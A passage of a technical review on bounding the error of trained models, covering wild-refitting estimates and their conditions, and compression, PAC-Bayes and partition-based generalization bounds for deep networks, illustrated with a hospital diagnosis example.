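In one test, Wainwright fitted a curve to noisy points. The true curve was a step function with three flat pieces, blurred by increasing amounts to make it smoother. Tikhonov smoothing penalizes the squared differences between neighbouring values and suits smooth curves. Total-variation smoothing penalizes the absolute differences, which allows occasional jumps and suits steps. As the blur increased, the excess risk of Tikhonov smoothing fell and that of total variation rose. The wild estimates at ρ = 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 followed both trends, and Wainwright used them to choose between the two methods at each level of blur. The results are shown only as graphs, with no number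 given for the gap between the estimated and true excess risk.

A second test used motion-capture data of a person picking something up, with 41 markers on the body and 238 video frames. The task was to recover the markers' three-dimensional positions from two-dimensional views with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25. There are 29,274 unknown coordinates and only 19,516 measurements, so the method needs a constraint. Wainwright limited the nuclear norm of the matrix of positions, which favours movements made up of a few basic shapes, and tried nine limits between 200 and 900. At 900 the reconstructed figure spun erratically, and at 200 it shrank. The wild estimates were computed for ρ between 1.0 and 1.2, and they exceeded the true error once ρ was large enough. At ρ = 1.2, the estimate was lowest for a limit of about 330, which also gave a sensible reconstruction.

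In the third set of tests, Wainwright removed noise from photographs, including one of 512 by 512 pixels, with a method that relies on a deep network. The inputs are pixel positions, and the labels are the noisy brightness values. The network had already been trained on a large collection of natural images, so refitting meant running the denoiser again on a perturbed image, which takes far less computation than retraining the network. Wainwright tried ρ = 1.0, 1.15 and 1.30 with three kinds of noise.

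For a picture of a sloth with Gaussian noise, ρ = 1.15 was enough for an upper bound on the error. Choosing the amount of smoothing by this bound gave exactly the same error as choosing it with knowledge of the clean image. A picture of a parrot had noise from a Student t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values than a Gaussian, and the upper bound required ρ = 1.30. At ρ = 1.0 the estimate was far too low and sometimes negative, which is impossible for a mean squared error. A picture of a starfish had strong noise in a central band and little elsewhere. Setting ρ to 1.30 again gave an upper bound, but the smoothing chosen by that bound was somewhat worse than the best choice, especially at high noise levels.

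These values of ρ are well below the 2 to 4 that the theory requires in the least-squares example, so the bounds can be fairly tight in practice. But the right value was 1.15 for one picture and 1.30 for another, and Wainwright could identify it only by comparing the estimates with the clean image, whereas a hospital has no equivalent reference.

### Other losses and asymmetric noise

For losses other than squared loss, the size of a residual doesn't by itself determine how hard it pulls on the model. The slope of the loss does, so Hu and Simchi-Levi perturb slopes instead of predictions. One of their papers covers Bregman losses. To construct such a loss, take a convex function φ and draw its tangent line at the prediction. The loss is the height of φ above that line at the label. With φ(u) = u², this is squared loss, and for every Bregman loss the best prediction is still the average label.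 The new label y_i° solves

φ′(y_i°) = φ′(f(x_i)) − ρ ε_i e_i

and the analyst retrains once, as before. For squared loss, this is the original method with a different scaling of ρ. The noise still has to be symmetric.

With probability at least 1 − 8δ, the resulting guarantee bounds the excess risk by the sum of the wild optimism, the usual corrections and the entire training loss. In the least-squares example, the training loss is 0.99, so the bound is at least 0.99 even though the excess risk is 0.01. More data doesn't help, because the training loss approaches the irreducible risk. For losses whose curvature varies, this paper's version of the wild optimism also has a part that grows with the variance of the residuals and doesn't vanish in large samples.

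"Doubly wild" refitting, from another paper by Hu and Simchi-Levi, avoids adding the training loss and allows asymmetric noise. Asymmetry matters for the hospital because a patient with a 30% chance of disease has a noise value of 0.7 or −0.3, and flipping the signs produces −0.7 and 0.3, which never occur. A standard remedy is to subtract an independent copy of the noise, since the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric. The proof must then limit how far the procedure can follow the noise in both directions, and a single refit limits it in only one.

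The analyst therefore computes the slope g_i of the loss at the pilot's prediction for each case and makes two sets of labels. In one set, the slope of the loss at f(x_i) is −2ρ₁ε_i g_i, and in the other it is +2ρ₂ε_i g_i. Retraining on each gives two refitted models and two wild optimisms, Opt₁ and Opt₂. With both refitted models at a distance of 2r from f, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − 6 exp(−t²),

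E(f) ≤ (β/α) (Ê(f) + Opt₁ + Opt₂ + B) + ((3√(ln n) + 9) r + ‖f† − f*‖) · 2√2 βσt/(α√n)

Here α and β are the lowest and highest curvature of the loss, B is the sum of two pilot errors, and σ describes the spread of the slopes at f*. Hu and Simchi-Levi also prove that B is at most a multiple of the wild optimisms if the model class is rich enough. Wainwright had only argued that B should be small. The multiple depends on how far the pilot is from f*, and the analyst doesn't know that distance.

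In the least-squares example with a known radius, the two wild optimisms add up to 0.08, compared with a limit of 0.04 from the single refit, so allowing asymmetric noise doubles the limit. The rule for finding the radius has a larger effect. It gives 0.8 instead of the 0.2 from Wainwright's rule, which raises the limit on the excess risk to 0.64 before any corrections.

The ratio β/α is 1 for squared loss but can be very large for other losses. Cross-entropy meets the curvature condition only if the analyst keeps the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. With probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the ratio is about 9,800 if the model outputs the probability directly, and about 25 if it outputs the logarithm of the odds, as many neural networks do. Neither paper includes experiments.

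### Retraining on small subsamples

Retraining a large model even once can take too much compute. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, replace full retraining with many small runs, again for squared loss. They compute the residuals e_i and draw the random signs ε_i once for the whole data set. In each of K rounds, they draw a random subsample, add the perturbations ρε_i e_i to the fitted values to get one set of labels, subtract them to get another, and train a model on each. They bound the optimism by the sum of the two wild optimisms, averaged over the rounds. Most of their tests use subsamples of n^0.6 cases, which is 251 out of 10,000 or about 4,000 out of a million.

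This paper also gives the first wild-refitting guarantee for random design, which covers new scans. Extending the guarantee to random design introduces a factor of at least 4 and another term with an unspecified constant. The factor grows with the ratio of the highest to the lowest input density, a dependence that Hu and Simchi-Levi call "a genuine weakness".

Small subsamples create another problem, because a model can fit noise much more easily in a few cases than in many. In the least-squares example, n^0.6 is 63, and a 10-parameter model fitted to 63 cases keeps 10/63 of the noise variance. At ρ = 1, each wild optimism is therefore about 0.16 and their sum is 0.31, about 30 times the true excess risk. The sum would match the true excess risk at a ρ of about 0.03, but the theorem holds only if the refitted models are at a distance of at least 6r, which requires a ρ of about 1.5 and gives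 a bound of about 0.48.

The guarantee also has a correction for the random choice of subsamples, 32rτ√(ln(K/δ))/√K, where τ is the largest possible size of the noise. It shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but not as the number of cases grows. For yes-or-no labels, τ is at most 1. With a radius of 0.1, ten rounds and an overall failure probability of 5%, this term alone is about 2.7, even though the squared loss of a predicted probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about two million rounds.

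Hu and Simchi-Levi ran four tests on a laptop with artificial data, so they could measure the true excess risk:

| Model | Function to learn | Training cases | Cases per refit | Rounds | ρ tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 hidden layers | Sine wave, 1 input | 500 to 4,000 | 41 to 144 | 30 | 0.1 to 5 |
| Random forest | Three steps, 1 input | 1,000 to 20,000 | 31 to 141 | 20 | 0.05 to 0.4 |
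| 5-layer Transformer | Waves, products and a jump, 5 inputs | 2,000 to 8,000 | 95 to 219 | 10 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Network with 5 hidden layers | Smooth waves and a kink, 5 inputs | 2,000 to 8,000 | 95 to 219 | 10 | 0.05 to 1 |

The last test had heavy-tailed noise from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and the others had Gaussian noise. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, used subsamples of only n^0.5 cases. In the first test, 30 rounds with two refits each use 8,640 training cases in total when n is 4,000, more than a single full retraining would use. The total falls below that of a full retraining with larger data sets or fewer rounds. For the Transformer with 8,000 cases, the 20 refits used 4,380 cases in total.

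Hu and Simchi-Levi describe the bound for the small network as "rather tight" when ρ is well chosen. They report that the bound remained effective for the random forest, and that it closely followed the true excess risk for the Transformer and, after tuning, under heavy-tailed noise. The paper presents these results in graphs, without giving the best ρ or the size of the gap between the bound and the true excess risk. The plotted bounds include only the wild optimism, not the correction for subsampling.

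The tests used a fixed list of values for ρ. The paper also has a version of the algorithm that finds ρ from the data. It uses the first few rounds to limit the radius, then raises ρ in the remaining rounds until the refitted models are far enough from f. But the formula for the radius contains another unspecified constant, and Hu and Simchi-Levi list the manual choice of ρ among the method's limitations. Raising ρ moves the refitted models further from f, which raises the bound. An analyst who doesn't know the true excess risk therefore can't tell from a low bound whether the model is good or ρ is too small.

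## Conditions behind the refitting guarantee

Wainwright's theorems rule out a misleadingly low bound only when the training procedure, the model class and the noise meet certain conditions. A user with a deep network can check only some of these conditions.

### Exact minimization

The theorems treat training as a search that finds the model with the lowest training loss in a fixed class. Deep networks train by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps and may stop well short of the minimum. This matters because the guarantee depends on W, the most that any model at a given distance can follow the artificial noise. An exact refit attains W. A refit that stops early may follow the noise less closely, which makes the bound too low. If its training loss is η above the minimum, comparing it with the model that attains W gives

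W(‖f_ρ − f‖) ≤ Opt_ρ + η/(2ρ)

In the least-squares example with 10 parameters and 1,000 cases, the refit at ρ = 2 has a training loss of about 3.9. If the refit misses the minimum by 1%, η is about 0.04, so W could be 0.03 when the wild optimism is 0.02.

Users can't measure η because they don't know the minimum, but they can test whether training is exact by setting ρ = 0. The new labels are then the network's own predictions, which an exact minimizer would reproduce perfectly. If retraining from a new random start gives different predictions on the training scans, the procedure isn't exact. Matching predictions are weaker evidence, because labels without noise may be easier to fit. Users can be certain that training found the minimum only when the training loss is zero, and in that case wild refitting fails for another reason, explained below.

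Another obstacle is that many developers train with weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Wainwright's analysis covers hard limits on the predictions and leaves penalties to future work. Of the tests on curves, motion capture and images, only the motion-capture test used a hard limit.

### Convexity

A model class is convex if averaging the predictions of any two of its models gives the predictions of a model in the class. Linear models have this property. Networks of a fixed size generally don't, because the average of two networks is a network of twice the width.

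Wainwright's first theorem doesn't need convexity. The second, which limits the radius, needs either convexity or a weaker condition called firm non-expansiveness. Let f_u be the model that training returns when the labels are f*(x_i) + u_i. The condition is that, for every possible noise u,

‖f_u − f†‖² ≤ (1/n) Σ u_i (f_u(x_i) − f†(x_i))

It implies that noise in the labels never moves the model further than the size of the noise itself. Nobody can verify this without knowing f*. But an exact minimizer over a convex class would satisfy the same inequality with f in place of f*, which becomes

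‖f_ρ − f‖² ≤ ρ Opt_ρ

After a refit, the user knows both sides of the inequality. In the least-squares example at ρ = 2, both are 0.04. If a network violates the inequality, its class isn't convex or its training isn't exact, but the condition may still fail for other noise even if the network satisfies it. All the published rules for finding the radius assume convexity or non-expansiveness, including those in the doubly wild and subsampling papers by Hu and Simchi-Levi.

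### Noise and loss

The noise values must be independent given the inputs. Suppose that one of the 10 parameters in the least-squares example is an intercept, and that any two noise values have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because one slightly miscalibrated instrument measured all the samples. The shared part of the noise doesn't average out, so the true excess risk doubles to about 0.02. The intercept absorbs this shared part, so the residuals don't contain it, and the wild optimism stays about the same. A hospital can look for repeat patients and shared laboratory batches, but it can't detect an error common to all the labels by checking the residuals.

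Noise symmetry is easy to check for yes-or-no labels. It holds only if every uncertain case has exactly a 50% chance of either label. Wainwright expects asymmetric noise to weaken the guarantee by about a factor of two. The doubly wild method handles asymmetric noise with a second refit.

The random-design theorem in Hu and Simchi-Levi's subsampling paper has stricter conditions. The noise must be bounded, and its distribution can't depend on the input. A scan with a 30% chance of disease has noise of 0.7 or −0.3, whereas one with a 5% chance has noise of 0.95 or −0.05, so the hospital's labels violate the second condition. The paper's tests violate the first, because they used Gaussian and Student t noise, which are unbounded.

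The extensions beyond squared loss require the loss to be strongly convex. This is the easiest condition to check because the user chooses the loss and can calculate its curvature. For cross-entropy, refitting adds a second reason to keep predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. In the doubly wild method with a noise scale of 1, an ill patient with a predicted probability of 30% can receive a new label of −1.1. Cross-entropy then has no minimum and keeps falling as the prediction approaches 0, so training pushes the prediction to whatever limit the user has set.

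### New outcomes or new patients

Most of the theorems assume a fixed design. For a hospital with 10,000 training scans, the guarantee therefore applies only to those same scans with freshly drawn outcomes. This suits image denoising, where the user wants the brightness at exactly the pixels in the data, but it doesn't suit diagnosis, where the model must make predictions for new scans.

The two kinds of excess risk can be very different. A network could return the true chance of disease for each training scan and 0 for every other scan. Its fixed-design excess risk would be zero, but doctors who relied on it would send every new patient home. Its excess risk on new patients would be the average of the squared chance of disease, which is at least 0.2² = 0.04 if 20% of patients are ill.

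The error can also go the other way. The excess risk of Hsu's nearest-neighbour classifier approaches zero on new cases, but the classifier does badly if the scans it was trained on come with new outcomes, because it has fitted the noise in the old outcomes.

The guarantees claimed in the abstract of the paper about Bregman losses changed between versions, so it matters which version a reader relies on. Version 1's abstract claimed guarantees for both fixed and random design, while version 7's claims them only for fixed design. Hu and Simchi-Levi now list random design as an open question, and their subsampling paper describes all earlier work on wild refitting as limited to fixed design.

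The earlier argument for random design used algorithmic stability, which means that removing or replacing one training case changes the result of training very little. It added several terms to the fixed-design bound, including

√( (M² + 36ML²/α) / (2nδ) )

where M is the largest possible loss, L is the steepest slope of φ, α is its lowest curvature and the total failure probability is 11δ. For squared loss on probabilities, M is 1, L is 2 and α is 2. With 10,000 cases and a total failure probability of 5%, this term is 0.90, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 80 million cases. A network that memorizes its training labels isn't stable anyway, because removing a patient's case can completely change its prediction for that patient.

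### What the random-design theorem costs

The subsampling paper of March 2026 has a theorem for new inputs. The theorem requires the model class to be correctly specified, meaning that it contains f*. A large network may come close to f*, but the hospital can't confirm that the class contains f* itself.

The theorem also restricts the Fourier coefficients of the functions in the class. The coefficient at frequency k measures how much of a wave of that frequency a function contains. For d inputs, the coefficients of every function in the class must be at most M_v/|k|^v, for some constant M_v and some v greater than d/2. Hu and Simchi-Levi call this assumption mild, and it is mild with one input, since it allows functions with jumps.

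The theorem requires v, the exponent at which a function's Fourier coefficients decay, to be greater than half the number of inputs. With two or more inputs, this excludes even f(x) = x₁, the function that returns its first input. Fourier analysis treats the two ends of the input range as joined, so this function jumps from 1 back to 0 where they meet. Its coefficients along that input are 1/(2π|k|), which corresponds to v = 1. The paper's result for Transformers also guarantees only v = 1. The theorem covers neither of the paper's two tests, which have five inputs and therefore need v above 2.5. The function in the Transformer test contains a jump, which limits v to 1, and the one in the heavy-tailed test contains an absolute value, which limits v to 2.

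The guarantee also requires the density of the inputs to be above zero everywhere in the range. The bound multiplies the fixed-design result by four times the ratio of the highest density to the lowest. If ten independent inputs each have a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 1,024 and the multiplier is 4,096. For scans, the ratio is effectively infinite, because most possible combinations of pixels look like static, which no scanner produces. All four tests in the paper used uniformly distributed inputs, whose ratio is 1.

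The last cost is the added term with an unspecified constant, C:

C · (density ratio) · ln n · ln ln n · ln(1/δ) / n^(1 − d/(2v))

With v = d, uniform inputs, 10,000 cases and a total failure probability of 5%, the term is 0.98 times C. When v is closer to d/2, the term shrinks even more slowly as the number of cases grows. Hu and Simchi-Levi consider this dependence on the dimension a weakness too.

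### The terms that data can't supply

Even in fixed design, a user who meets every condition still needs values for the two corrections in Wainwright's first theorem: the pilot error A and the deviation term, (3r + ‖f† − f*‖) · 2‖w‖∞ t/√n. The largest noise value, ‖w‖∞, is at most 1 for yes-or-no labels. For a measurement such as blood pressure, there may be no known limit, and the largest residual is only an estimate because the fit may have absorbed some of the noise. The distance ‖f† − f*‖ is zero if the class contains f* and unknown otherwise. The pilot error A depends on the difference between the pilot and f* at every training input.

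These terms aren't small. In the least-squares example, the deviation term alone was about 0.135, more than thirteen times the true excess risk.

The radius r is a bigger problem because it has to be at least ‖f − f†‖. If the class contains f*, then f† is f*, and the square of this distance is the excess risk. The theorem therefore requires an upper limit on the quantity it is supposed to bound. In the least-squares example, someone who knows that r is at most 0.1 already knows that the excess risk is at most 0.01, and the theorem gives a weaker limit of 0.31. For yes-or-no labels and 10,000 scans, the deviation term alone adds about 0.25r to the limit. To certify an excess risk of 0.02, a vendor would need to know that r is below 0.08, and would therefore already know that the excess risk is below 0.0064.

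The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the second theorem, which limits the radius. With 10,000 yes-or-no labels, the theorem's t⁴/n term keeps the bound on excess risk at about 0.22 or higher, for any network, any choice of t and any units for the labels. That is more than the total squared loss of a rule that reports 20% for every patient, which is 0.16. Lowering the bound to 0.02 would take at least 110,000 scans, even if the wild optimism and the pilot error were negligible.

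Hu and Simchi-Levi's bound on the pilot errors of the doubly wild method multiplies the wild optimisms by 4βM/τ and an unspecified constant. M is an upper bound on the distance from the pilot to f*, and τ² is a lower bound on the variance of the loss's slope at every input. Both the distance and the variance are unknown. For yes-or-no labels, τ is close to zero if the outcome is nearly certain for some scans, which makes the bound very large.

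### Choosing ρ

Without a valid r, the user has no rule for choosing ρ either. In the least-squares example, the wild optimism is proportional to ρ, so a vendor could obtain almost any bound by changing ρ. Hu and Simchi-Levi tried values of ρ from 0.1 to 5 for their small network, and over that range the bound for this linear model would vary by a factor of 50. Their graphs show only what they call the "pure" wild optimism, and they could choose a good ρ because they knew the true excess risk.

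A hospital could use a simulation to choose ρ. It would treat its network as f*, draw artificial labels from the network's predicted probabilities, and train a second network on them. The second network's true excess risk is known, so the hospital can look for a ρ at which the wild estimate exceeds it, then use that ρ on the real data. This is better than guessing, but it depends on the original network resembling f* and requires several more training runs.

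### Networks that fit every label

Deep networks often have enough weights to fit all their training labels exactly, as Zhang and colleagues showed even for random labels. Suppose that f(x_i) = y_i for every case. The network's error at each training input is then the noise itself, f(x_i) − f*(x_i) = w_i, so

E(f) = Opt(f) = (1/n) Σ w_i²

The fixed-design excess risk is the average squared noise, which in a large data set is close to the noise variance. If every scan corresponds to a 30% chance of disease, the excess risk is about 0.21.

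If the network is used as its own pilot, all the residuals are zero, so the new labels equal the old ones whatever the signs and ρ are. An exact refit returns the same predictions, so the wild optimism is 0. Doubling it gives an upper limit of 0 on the excess risk, which is actually 0.21.

This is consistent with the theorem. The class contains a model that fits the labels perfectly, and if it also contains f*, the radius must be at least the root-mean-square noise, which is about 0.46. The theorem then requires a refitted model at least 0.92 away from f. Every refit is at distance zero, so no ρ meets this condition. Only the pilot error contains information about the noise, and the user can't compute it.

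A near-perfect fit is more dangerous, because the procedure still produces a plausible number. For a linear model with 1,000 cases and noise of variance 1, let s be the number of parameters divided by 1,000. The true excess risk is s on average, and the training loss is 1 − s. Refitting keeps a share s of the artificial noise, so the wild optimism is about ρs(1 − s). Wainwright's simplified rule for the radius leads to ρ = 4, as in the earlier example, and to a limit of 8s(1 − s):

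| Parameters | Training loss | True excess risk | Limit from the simplified procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The models with 10 and 990 parameters get the same limit, although the larger model has about a hundred times the excess risk. Above 875 parameters, the limit is lower than the true excess risk. The training loss differs between the models, but the user has to know the noise variance to tell whether a low loss means that the labels contain little noise or that the model has memorized the noise.

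Stopping training early would leave larger residuals, but the network would no longer minimize the training loss. A richer class doesn't help either. Hu and Simchi-Levi prove for two very rich classes of functions of one input that the wild noise terms limit the pilot error, and they find it "highly plausible" that this extends to many deep networks. Their proofs require that the trained function can be adjusted slightly at any training input. But such a function could always reduce its training loss by moving closer to a label it had missed, so an exact minimizer would have to fit every label.

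A different pilot can restore the perturbation. Its residuals have to resemble the true noise, so it must be close to f* and not have memorized the same labels. The hospital could split its cases into ten parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other nine. If the original network can fit any labels exactly, it will also fit the new ones, and the wild optimism will be ρ times the pilot's average squared residual. But the hospital can calculate that average without a wild refit, because it is the cross-validation estimate of the pilot's total risk, and wild refitting was meant to make cross-validation unnecessary.

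### Certificates and estimates

The right-hand side of a theorem is a certificate only if it is complete and every unknown term in it has a justified upper limit. Wainwright's method requires a limit on the noise, a valid radius, a limit on the pilot error, and either a reason to believe that the class contains f* or limits on the class's distance from f* and on the empirical excess risk. The result then holds with the stated probability for new outcomes at the training inputs. Such limits may be available for a well-understood linear model, but nobody has shown how to get them for a deep network.

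The wild optimism on its own, the radius from the simplified rule, and the curves in the published graphs are all estimates. An estimate can be useful without being an upper bound. Wainwright's image tests, for example, needed only a number that was lowest near the best amount of smoothing. But δ applies only to the complete inequality. If the vendor's 0.02 is twice the wild optimism at a ρ that seemed reasonable, the vendor has no basis for adding "with 95% probability".

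## Bounds on total error computed from training data

A vendor who wants a complete certificate for a deep network can bound the total risk, R(f), instead of the excess risk. This bound needs no radius, no pilot predictor and no limit on the noise, and it covers new patients as long as the training cases are independent draws from the population. But it must still account for the search over networks during training.

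The classical fix splits the failure probability equally among the possible models, but unequal shares work just as well if the analyst fixes them before seeing the data. Suppose model h gets the share δP(h), where the weights P(h) of all the models add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

where R̂(h) is now the training error. If the analyst gave the network that training eventually finds a weight of one in a million, the margin for 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05 is only 2.9 points. The hard part is choosing weights in advance that favour the networks training will find.

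### Compression

Compression bounds favour networks with short descriptions. Suppose a code describes each model by a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. A model with a description of ℓ bits can then have the weight 2^(−ℓ), because these weights never add up to more than 1. The margin becomes

√( (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

For a margin of 10 points at δ = 0.05, the hospital's 10,000 scans allow a description of up to 284 bits, or about 36 bytes. ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, allows about 4.6 kilobytes. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25.6 million weights, which take up about 100 megabytes at 32 bits each.

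Random labels show why the bound must increase with description length. Random ten-class labels for 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces all of them almost certainly has a description at least that long. A description of that length gives a margin of about 107 percentage points, and since error cannot exceed 100%, the bound correctly rules out no error rate.

To get short descriptions, developers restrict training to a few directions in the space of weights, round the results and encode them efficiently. The early bounds were weak. Göring and colleagues report that a 2019 bound by Zhou and colleagues was about 46% for a network with an error rate of about 1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds of 11.6% on MNIST and about 58% on CIFAR-10.

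Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2024. They combined rounding with a small trainable correction to the model's weights, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. But Than and Phan point out that heavy compression can produce a poor model, and that a bound for the compressed model need not hold for the original.

A more recent approach is to describe only the last stage of training. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained an 18-layer image network, ResNet-18, on half of their CIFAR-10 training images, then used the other half to train a small correction and compute the bound. The first-stage weights added nothing to the bound because they were fixed before the second half was used. The correction took up about 30 bytes, and the compressed network had a bound of 20.2% and a measured error of 15.0%. However,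 the search for the best bound tended to select corrections so small that they barely improved the network, if at all, so nearly all the learning took place on the first half of the images, which weren't used to compute the bound.

### PAC-Bayes

Most networks have no short description, and if the weights can be any real numbers, each exact network has a prior probability of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by certifying a distribution over similar networks. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a probability distribution over networks, called the prior, Q₀. Training produces another distribution, the posterior, Q, and the system makes each prediction with a network drawn at random from Q.

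The cost of the search is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q₀), the average of ln(Q/Q₀) over networks drawn from Q. It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged, and it grows as Q concentrates on networks that were unlikely under the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Here R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the average training error and the average true risk of the networks in the cloud, and kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The certificate is the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality. A simpler but looser version adds √(K/2) to the training error, where K is the right-hand side of the inequality. With 60,000 cases, a training error of 1%, a divergence of 600 and δ = 0.025, the simpler version gives 8.1% and the full inequality gives 3.1%.

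Q typically adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the prior uses the same σ, the divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.01, moving a million weights by 0.01 each gives a divergence of 500,000, ten times the number of training images in CIFAR-10, which makes the bound vacuous. A larger σ reduces the divergence but makes the predictions less accurate. In a test by Göring and colleagues, adding noise of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%.

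In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) successfully applied the approach to a network with many more weights than training cases. They searched for the posterior with the lowest bound and obtained an error bound of about 17% on MNIST, where the measured error was about 2.5%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later obtained a bound of about 2.3%, with a measured error of about 1.4%.

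Much of that improvement came from better priors. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) describes a procedure in which the analyst first trains a network on part of the data and centres the prior on its weights. The analyst then continues training from those weights to minimise the bound, and computes the certificate on cases not used to build the prior.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, object that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, training the prior on part of the data amounts to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, because the posterior stays almost identical to the prior and performs no better. Experiments by Bazinet and colleagues support this objection. When they trained the prior for CIFAR-10 on 60% or 70% of the available images, the divergence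 between the posterior and the prior was only 1.6. The bound on the randomized network's error was 14.0%, and its measured error was 11.3%.

García-Pérez and colleagues obtain non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 with priors that use no data, but they concede that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from a test set. Their method also requires many predictions, because no formula gives the average training error over the distribution of networks, so they estimate it from 150,000 randomly drawn networks.

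*From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) tries to get a good prior without splitting the data. It trains the prior with differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training that no single example can change the result much. The prior can then depend on the data only to a limited degree, and the bound includes a correction for this dependence. The bounds are non-vacuous on MNIST.

The second approach, in *Certifying Deep Network Risks and Individual Predictions with PAC-Bayes Loss* (NeurIPS 2025), uses a "localized" prior concentrated near the weights that ordinary training tends to produce. It reports certificates typically within three points of the test error at ImageNet scale, far tighter than earlier PAC-Bayes bounds. The paper also proves that the bound shrinks for wider networks and larger data sets, but the proof assumes that the networks behave almost like linear models during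 training. Someone relying on such a certificate should also ask how the developer located the prior, because the basic theorem doesn't allow the prior to depend on the certification data unless the bound is corrected, as in the privacy method.

A PAC-Bayes certificate covers the randomized system, which might give the same patient different answers on different days. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the hospital could instead use the majority vote of all the networks. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the networks are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the networks' average error rate. A 3% certificate for the randomized system therefore implies a 6% certificate for the vote.

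Hospitals would usually prefer to run the single network at the centre of the distribution over networks. Toure and Stephens study when a certificate can cover that network, in the case where each layer's weight matrix is a product of two smaller matrices (*When Does a Low-Rank Bayesian Neural Network Certify Its Deterministic Center?*). Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the network unchanged but changes a naive certificate, so the bound has to correct for this rescaling.

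Users also have to check which loss a PAC-Bayes certificate bounds. In *Self-Certified Deep Metric Learning with N-Tuple Losses*, Meggison, Zhou and Kabán trained networks on CIFAR-10 to find the one image in a small group that shows the same kind of object as a reference image. Because the groups share images, n images in groups of N count as only n/N independent cases in the bound. For groups of three, the certificate bounded the error on this task at 21% with 97.5% probability, and the measured error was 17%.

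For groups of four, five and six, however, the paper lists certificates of 25%, 30% and 23% but measured errors of 31%, 36% and 41%, so these certificates cannot be valid limits on the error rate. They may instead limit the smoother surrogate loss used to train the networks, which would also cast doubt on the 21%.

### Partitions of the input space

Than and Phan propose a bound that needs neither a prior nor a compressed network. The analyst divides the input space into K regions and counts the training cases n_i in each. With probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, the claimed bound is

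R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( û ln(1/δ₁) ) + g

with

û = γ/(2n) + (γ²/2) Σ (n_i/n)² + γ² √( (2/n) ln(2K/δ₂) )

g = (1 + √2) √( ln(4K/δ₂) ) Σ √n_i / n + 4T ln(4K/δ₂) / n

Here T is the number of regions that contain training cases, and γ is a constant slightly above 1. Many small regions make û smaller but g larger.

Than and Phan computed bounds on total error for 30 publicly available, unmodified networks trained on the 1,281,167 ImageNet images, using 200 regions and a stated confidence of 95%. An older ResNet-50 had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 23.9% and a bound of 39.6%. A large Vision Transformer had a training error of 3.5%, a test error of 20.3% and a bound of 30.0%.

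Both bounds are 26.5 points above the training error, because the training error is the only term in the formula that depends on the network. This margin comes from regions that Than and Phan found by clustering a separate set of ImageNet images. With regions around random points in the space of possible images, the margin was 36.7 points. Better regions could hardly reduce the 26.5-point margin, since 200 regions with exactly equal numbers of images would still give 25.9 points.

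The margin grows quickly as the data set shrinks. With the same settings and perfectly equal regions, it would be about 97 points for 50,000 images. Bazinet and colleagues got partition bounds of about 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10 for their own networks, which they call almost trivial because random guessing has an error rate of 90% on both. ImageNet has more than twenty times as many training images as either data set. Than and Phan found the same weakness when they classified news items by topic. With a data set of about 100,000 items, the bounds were between 78% and 81%, although test errors were below 3%. For the hospital's 10,000 scans, the margin would be about 80 points even with the best number of equal regions.

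The formula is loose and, more seriously, fails for some models. A model could store all the ImageNet training images with their labels and give a wrong answer for every other image. Its training error would be zero, so the formula would limit its true error to 26.5%, yet it would be wrong on practically every new image. Than and Phan state the theorem for any model, including one that depends on the training data, so this example contradicts it.

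The proof appears to go wrong where it treats the model as fixed and then averages over the models training might return. This step would be valid if the model were independent of the training data, but a trained model can reveal a great deal about that data. Real networks can also behave much like the lookup table, as the random-label experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed.

The theorem holds for a network that was fixed before the cases arrived, but the 30 networks were trained on the same images used in the formula. Although their bounds are above their measured errors, the proof doesn't justify the stated 95%, so the bounds are not certificates in the sense a hospital needs.

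*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) calls for similar caution. It reports an error bound of 8.8% for an MNIST network with 4.2 million weights and a test error of 0.8%. A conventional PAC-Bayes bound for the same network is 947%. The new bound is 8.7 percentage points above the training error for both this network and one with a tenth as many weights. If that gap doesn't depend on what a network has learned, the lookup table is a counterexample to this bound too.

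### Disagreement with a simpler model

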